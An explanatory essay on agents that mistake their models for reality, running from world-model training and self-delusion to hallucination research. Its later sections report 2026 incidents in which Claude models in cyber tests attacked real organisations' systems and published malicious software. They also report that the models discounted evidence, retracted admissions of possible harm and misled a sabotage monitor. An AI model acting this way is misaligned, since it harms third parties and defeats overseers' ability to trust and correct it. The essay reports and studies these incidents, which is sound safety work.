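In a test on a simulated four-legged robot, *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) found that a policy trained without the uncertainty penalty earned more reward in the learned model but visited more uncertain states. Larger penalties narrowed the gap between reward in the model and reward in the simulator. *HaWMPO* (2026) uses a related method that gives less weight to simulated runs that a separate network rates as unreliable. That network is trained on hand-designed warning signs, such as inconsistent depth, and may miss other kinds of error.

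The penalty can also stop an agent from discovering something better. In an example from Ni and colleagues, an agent chooses between two slot machines but has records of only one, which pays out half the time. With a heavy penalty, the agent always plays the familiar machine, however good the other is. Without a penalty, it tries the unfamiliar machine and then sticks with whichever pays more. In their movement tasks, a small penalty left the average score almost unchanged at 80.4, and the largest cut it to 57.4. But the best setting varied by task, and adding a penalty raised the score on one hopping task from 54.2 to 105.8.

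Disagreement between models can reveal a lack of data but not a causal mistake that they all share. Whether a penalty for disagreement would stop the barometer agent from holding the needle therefore depends on how its models represent that action. If holding the needle counts as a separate action that never appears in the records, the models will probably disagree about its effects, and the penalty may deter the agent. If a held needle counts as just another high reading, the models have plenty of data on high readings, so they will all predict a 12% chance of a storm and the penalty will be close to zero.

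### New data and repairs

New observations can correct this kind of mistake. If the barometer agent held the needle up for 30 days, it would expect three or four storms and see about nine. The experiment would cost 1.5 in total.

An agent needs new data because its behaviour changes as it learns. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that a fixed simulator fails most often in states that a changed policy visits. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a robot's original policy, improved the policy inside the model, and then retrained the model with 1,000 runs of the improved policy. On a standard set of simulated robot tasks, average success rose from 40.5% to 69.5%. An earlier world-model method with the same number of runs reached 50.9%, and training directly on the tasks reached 44.6%.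 Jiang and colleagues also used a better video model and shorter rollouts, so we don't know how much of the gain came from the new data. In later work on six real-robot tasks, Zhou and colleagues raised average success from 39.2% to 55.8% without collecting new data partway through.

Collecting data can be expensive or dangerous, especially if the model's errors concern accidents. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes asking people which of two simulated runs is more physically realistic. The wording matters because someone asked which run does better might choose one where the agent reaches its goal by passing through a wall, but would reject that run if asked which is more realistic.

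Their method concentrates the comparisons on situations where the models disagree. In a ten-by-ten maze, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correct predictions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the starting situations were chosen at random. A program that knew the real maze made the comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would do. People easily spot an agent walking through a wall, but someone who believed that barometer needles cause storms would see nothing unrealistic in a simulation where holding the needle up kept the weather calm.

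### Checking the model's ranking

Before relying on a model, engineers can check whether it ranks a few policies correctly. Zhou and colleagues ran two policies on each of three tasks, 120 times in the model and 120 times on the robot. The rank correlation between the six pairs of success rates was 0.94, as it would be if the two rankings differed only by a swap of two neighbouring results. But this check covers only the policies tested, and further training in the model may produce policies that exploit errors the check missed.

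Matching success rates can also hide errors about how policies fail. A robot that drops a phone and one that never picks it up both score zero, but only the first is likely to break the phone. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compared simulated runs with reference runs and found that models that agreed well on overall success could still be wrong about which failures occurred, or when. The models also often understated how much a change in the scene would affect success.

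## Recognising when an agent takes its model for the world

New observations can correct an agent's model only if the agent updates on them. Some agents receive plenty of evidence that their model is wrong and don't learn from it. They may mistake their own output for evidence, perceive what they expect instead of what is there, or explain away whatever doesn't fit. A planner that exploits errors in its model has a different fault, since it may update correctly on everything it sees.

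### Treating one's own actions as evidence

One way to build an agent is to train a network on records of an expert's actions, then let it take whatever action it predicts the expert would take next. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can go wrong, using an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is, so in every record he or she opens a box and finds the prize. The records include the expert's choices and their results, but not what the expert knew.

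The network predicts the expert as well as possible. It gives each box a 50% chance until the expert chooses, and then correctly predicts a prize. But suppose the network has to choose, and it picks box 1 at random and records the choice as if the expert had made it. Since the expert opens box 1 only when the prize is there, the network then predicts a prize with certainty. It would do the same after picking box 2, although the true chance is 50% either way. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

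A sailor would make the same mistake by pushing the barometer's needle up, forgetting he had done so, and later taking the high reading as a sign of good weather. He would put the chance of a storm at 12% instead of 31%, even if he fully understood how air pressure works.

The delusion can survive bad results. In another of the paper's examples, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The network starts by giving each machine a 20% chance of being the best. Suppose it plays machine 3 and wins nothing. If it counts its own choice as evidence, the chance that machine 3 is the best becomes

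(0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.03 / 0.09 ≈ 33%

So losing has made the network more confident in the machine. After five losses in a row, its confidence would be 89%.

The remedy is to treat the agent's own actions as interventions. The network chose machine 3 without knowing which was best, so the choice reveals nothing about the machines, and the factors of 0.6 and 0.1 drop out:

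(0.2 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.75) = 0.05 / 0.65 ≈ 8%

Ortega and colleagues ran each method three times for 20 rounds. The network that counted its choices as evidence mostly played a wrong machine in two of its three runs. In one of them, it played the same bad machine 19 times and won five times. The network that treated its choices as interventions tried more machines early on, and over the last five rounds of each run it chose the best machine 14 times out of 15 in total.

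This remedy depends on causal knowledge. If a host put the prize in whichever box the player chose, the network's certainty after choosing would be justified. The records alone don't show which game it is playing, because in both games every opened box contains a prize.

More records of the same kind don't help, because the expert would still find the prize in every one. Ortega and colleagues point out that even a dataset containing every possible sequence of actions and results would have this fault, because what the expert knew influenced both the choice and the outcome. The network could learn correctly if the expert were available during training. It would make its own choice, observe the result, and then learn what the expert would have done in its place. Because its own choices would be unrelated to the expert's private knowledge, it would learn to ignore them as evidence. With only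 recorded data, someone has to supply assumptions about what the expert knew.

Language models run the same risk, because the text they have already written becomes part of the input for their next prediction. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts a customer's correction that the menu has tacos instead, and then goes back to cheeseburgers. They expect the problem to be small when observations reveal most of what the expert knew.

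To detect self-delusion, we can question the agent after it has acted but before it sees the result. If its beliefs have changed about things the action couldn't have affected, it is treating its own action as evidence about the world.

### Letting expectation drown out the senses

Brains may use a version of this remedy. When the brain sends a command to a muscle, it is thought to send a copy to the sensory system, which can then take into account the sensations the movement causes. Ortega and colleagues mention this as a possible reason why people can't tickle themselves. But a brain that correctly separates its own actions from outside events can still give its expectations too much weight.

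Albert Powers, Christoph Mathys and Philip Corlett (2017) induced hallucinations experimentally in *Pavlovian conditioning–induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors*. Volunteers lay in a brain scanner, saw a checkerboard pattern and heard a faint tone in background noise. They pressed a button to report whether they had heard the tone, and held it down longer the more confident they were. At first the tone usually accompanied the checkerboard, but as the session went on it became fainter and was more often missing. Reporting a tone when none had played counted as a conditioned hallucination.

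The four groups, each of about 15 people, were people with psychosis who heard voices, people with psychosis who didn't, self-described psychics who heard voices but had no diagnosis, and people with neither voices nor a diagnosis. All the groups sometimes heard tones that weren't there. The two groups of voice-hearers did so nearly five times as often as the last group, and were about 28% more confident when they did. A mathematical model fitted to the answers suggested that voice-hearers gave expectation more weight relative to sound. People with psychosis, whether or not they heard voices, were slower to recognise that the link between checkerboard and tone had changed.

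A small calculation shows how expectation can make someone hear a tone that wasn't played. Suppose the pairings have taught them to expect a tone 90% of the time, or odds of 9 to 1. If they hear only noise, and this is three times as likely without a tone as with one, the odds fall to 3 to 1, so they still think there is a 75% chance of a tone. Someone with the same expectation but better hearing, for whom hearing only noise is 20 times as likely without a tone, would put the chance at 31%.

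Later studies support the link with hallucinations but complicate the explanation. Eren Kafadar and colleagues (2022) gave the task to 249 people who had hallucinations and 209 who didn't. In *Conditioned Hallucinations and Prior Overweighting Are State-Sensitive Markers of Hallucination Susceptibility*, they report that false tones were related more closely to how often people had hallucinated recently than to how often they had at their worst. In *Evidence for Reduced Sensory Precision and Increased Reliance on Priors in Hallucination-Prone Individuals in a General Population Sample*, David Benrimoh and colleagues (2024) tested 88 people from the general public using speech instead of tones. People prone to hallucinations again relied more on expectation, but they were also worse at detecting real speech. Relying on expectation is reasonable when hearing is unreliable, so some of these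 people may have been sensibly combining poor evidence with their expectations.

Katharina Schmack and colleagues (2021) found something similar in mice, which showed their confidence by how long they waited for a reward. In *Striatal dopamine mediates hallucination-like perception in mice*, confident false reports became more common when the researchers made the mice expect more tones and when they raised dopamine levels in part of the brain.

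If an agent's expectations cause its false reports, changing what it expects should change how often it makes them, even when the input stays the same. If the errors came only from a faulty sensor, they would stay the same whatever the agent expected.

### Explaining evidence away

An agent can also perceive a clue accurately and misjudge what it implies. Suppose someone tells an agent that it is in a simulation, and the agent gives only a 1% chance that its surroundings are real. It then finds three independent clues, each 20 times likelier in a real setting than in a simulated one. The odds of a real setting were 1 to 99, and each clue multiplies them by 20:

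1/99 × 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000/99 ≈ 81 to 1, or about 99%

An agent that counts each clue as only 2 to 1 gets

1/99 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8/99, or about 7%

It would need seven such clues before it thought a real setting more likely than not.

Small ratios are sometimes correct, because designers may deliberately make a simulation realistic. A perfect replica would give the agent the same observations as the real thing, so no clue could favour either possibility. As with the colony ship, the two possibilities would still differ in what happened to other people.

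### The Claude incidents

In 2026 several Claude models from the AI company Anthropic made this mistake during cybersecurity tests that required them to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and they broke into real organisations' systems.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described three incidents found in a review of 141,006 test runs. According to Anthropic, the main cause was the models' false belief that what they found was part of the exercise. It called this belief arguably reasonable because the models had been told they were in a simulation. Anthropic blamed the test's set-up more than the models' conduct, considering the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure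 than a model alignment failure".

The three models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company's system, but carried on as if the company were part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Early on, it had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it later concluded that the internet was not real. One of its reasons was that the computers' clocks showed 2026. The date was correct, so the model was treating an accurate observation as evidence that its environment was fake. The third model, used for internal research, eventually recognised a real company and stopped.

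In September Anthropic revised this explanation and added a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It now blamed the models' biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively to justify what they were already doing) and recklessness (a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when that could cause harm). It also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

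#### Evidence of biased reasoning

To test how Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident on its own. The copies rated 79% of the results as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated only about 1% as signs of the real internet. It had treated 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%. The research model spent longer reasoning about whether its surroundings were real, and while doing so it treated 31% of the evidence as real, compared with 66% when copies saw each item alone.

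The comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat, because the copies hadn't read the rest of the transcript, including the statement that there was no internet. If the starting chance of a real setting is 1%, a clue that favours one by 20 to 1 raises the chance only to 17%, so an unbiased model could reasonably treat the first clue as part of a simulation. But a second such clue would raise the chance to 80%. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions and never changed its conclusion for long.

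Anthropic also replayed the transcript up to various points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after committing to the upload, the model acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the software went public. The evidence that the internet was real had been growing, so an agent that weighed it fairly would have become more worried.

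Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more often when told that its answer was a private note, in 27% of cases rather than 13%. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took the admission back in 56% of cases and stopped or did less in only 7%. In one exchange, it gave a 5% chance that its target was real. When asked why it was going ahead, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% or less.

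#### Evidence of recklessness

The researchers also added signs that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload, then let the model continue from there. The share of continuations in which the model said the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. Yet it still acted outside the test about 45% of the time, with or without the added signs.

Only a direct statement that the connection led to the public internet stopped the model from uploading the software by the original route. Even then, in 22% of those continuations, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder of which systems the task covered stopped the model 90% of the time when given immediately before the next action, but only 40% when given three turns earlier.

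Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It correctly treated the company as real, but wrongly treated access to the company's system as permitted. In continuations from its transcript, it acted on that system about 69% of the time, and evidence that the business had existed for years made almost no difference. A notice forbidding access cut the rate to about 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

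Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity and found weak evidence of doubts that Mythos 5 hadn't expressed. One of the tools it used can produce made-up explanations, so the changes in behaviour are much better evidence than this internal evidence.

METR, which evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate the incidents independently for an initial eight weeks. As of early December 2026, it doesn't appear to have published its findings. METR's November summary (2026) of its work on the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 covers a separate question, how much the model could contribute to AI research.

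### A wrong belief, or too little concern about being wrong

On one reading of these events, the models' main fault was a false belief about where they were. On another, they had enough doubt to stop but carried on anyway. Suppose finishing the exercise has a value of 1 and attacking a real organisation has a value of −50. Continuing is then worthwhile only if the chance of a real target is below 1 in 51, or about 2%. Even the agent that undercounts every clue, and whose estimate reaches only 7%, should give up the attack, and so should a model that puts the chance at 5%, as Mythos 5 did before lowering its estimate.

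A separate incident supports the second reading. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 again gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

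An agent's beliefs about what is real still seem to affect its actions. When Anthropic inserted a statement into the research model's reasoning that the target was real, the model backed off every time, but it never did when the inserted statement was that the internet was simulated. In simulated versions of the security test, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, but never while stating that both the systems and the people were real.

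That last result fits both readings, because a model already set to finish might produce whatever belief lets it continue. Mythos 5 tended to lower its estimate when challenged, which suggests that this happened at least some of the time. If so, the decision to continue partly produced the stated belief, and correcting that belief would not have been enough to stop the model.

#### What each reading implies for a remedy

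If false belief is the main problem, designers should give models better information and teach them to use it. The prompt can list exactly which systems a test covers, and the model can check whether its surroundings are real before doing anything risky. Training can reward the model for weighing evidence fairly. Separating the tests from the internet is worthwhile even if false belief is not the main problem.

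If the main problem is acting despite doubt, a model needs a rule that works even when it misjudges its surroundings. The document that sets out how Claude should behave already contains one. A model may say that it suspects a test, but "it's also prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real" (quoted in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). A model that followed this rule by stopping at every doubt couldn't complete a legitimate security exercise. Giving the model permission to stop reduces the pressure on it. When Anthropic offered the research model a command for ending a broken task without penalty, the model used it in every replay, within four turns of losing its target.

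Anthropic now trains models on impossible tasks where the only rewarded response is to accept failure. It left early versions of these tasks out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because it feared they made the model lazy, and now calls that a mistake. A version of the model trained on a broader set of such tasks had a median score of 2 for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, while the released model, which shared its earlier training, had a median of 4. This training might improve the model's judgement, its willingness to stop, or both, so its success doesn't show which reading is right.

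Testing is harder if a model's behaviour depends on whether it believes its surroundings are real. In a simulated test, a model's statement that its surroundings are fake is correct, and its behaviour there may not show what it would do elsewhere. Cheema reports that Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 linked an internal awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, but showed little about how this changed the model's behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful actions as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

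A model's account of its surroundings can also mislead whoever is monitoring it. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript past an automated monitor designed to catch sabotage and reckless behaviour. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the reasoning was removed and the monitor saw only the model's actions and their results, it flagged about half.
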